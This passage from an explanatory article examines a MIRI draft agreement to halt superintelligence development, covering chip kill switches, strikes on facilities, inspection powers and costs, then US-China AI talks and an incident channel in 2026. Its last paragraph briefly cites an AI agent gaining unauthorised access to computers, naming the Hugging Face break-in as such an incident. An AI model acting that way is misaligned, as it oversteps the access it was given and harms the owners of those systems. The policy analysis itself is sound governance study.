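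Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Members could also put their main data centres in third countries, which could seize them. These measures would work without the departing country's help, but each government would have to trust a rival not to use its switch in an unrelated dispute.

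As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and air strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. Except in an emergency, a country would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and stop once the threat ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

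A non-member would have made no such promise, and might treat the strike as the start of a war. The strike's legal basis is also doubtful. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers reject strikes against distant threats. The Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Scher and colleagues reply that countries which feared extinction would act anyway, so it is safer to agree on limits in advance. They cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

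The threat of force is least credible against the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Iran had no nuclear weapons when its nuclear sites were bombed, whereas no government bombed North Korea's sites after its 2006 nuclear test. Attacking an American or Chinese data centre would be far more dangerous than either. The agreement would therefore have to depend mainly on the United States and China each believing that a superintelligence would endanger its own people too.

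### Who would hold the power

Countries other than the United States and China would give up a lot of control under the MIRI draft. American and Chinese inspectors could each block any training run of more than 10^22 operations in any member country, and the two governments could amend the agreement without a vote by the other members. Countries already let international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, so inspection would not be a new concession, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not let two countries amend it for everyone. However, the draft allows the council to admit more members, and a body with many vetoes might react too slowly to a new training method.

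Governments could also misuse the power to track researchers and monitor computers. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because a handful of people at a private company could control a superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only if somebody would otherwise build a superintelligence soon and manage to control it. If neither is likely, the surveillance is the larger threat to freedom. Limiting these powers narrowly by law and having several countries supervise their use would reduce that threat in either case.

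The draft would also delay useful technology, possibly for decades. People could still use today's models and build specialised ones for medicine or science, but they would miss discoveries that only a more capable general model could make. How much this matters depends on how much risk the halt removes. If it removed a 10% chance of human extinction, it would save 800 million of the world's eight billion people on average, and few medical advances could save as many. If the chance were one in a million, it would save 8,000, and a single good drug could save more. Scher and colleagues rely on estimates of around 10%, which many experts share and others consider far too high.

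MIRI lists other drawbacks of the agreement, including the loss of America's lead in AI, leaks of sensitive information and damage to financial markets. It also says governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. MIRI therefore suggests starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs.

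### Where governments stood in late 2026

The 2025 campaign for red lines wanted governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, but in early December they did not appear close to one. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed on one narrow red line, that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They created no way to check that either country complies.

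The UN General Assembly voted in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel and the dialogue give governments evidence and a place to talk, but they cannot inspect data centres or punish countries. The following month, the United States told the Security Council it rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. President Trump has made clear he does not want to share America's technological lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

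Trump has been more willing to talk to China directly. At their summit in September 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two governments would have difficulty agreeing on a legal definition of the technology, since they don't agree on what to call it.

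Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting was due by November. That month, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the formal meeting took place.

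The incident channel resembles one of MIRI's early steps, but neither government has publicly agreed to limit training or allow inspections. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

Even the channel depends on domestic laws. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. The Hugging Face break-in was such an incident, but California does not consider it reportable.
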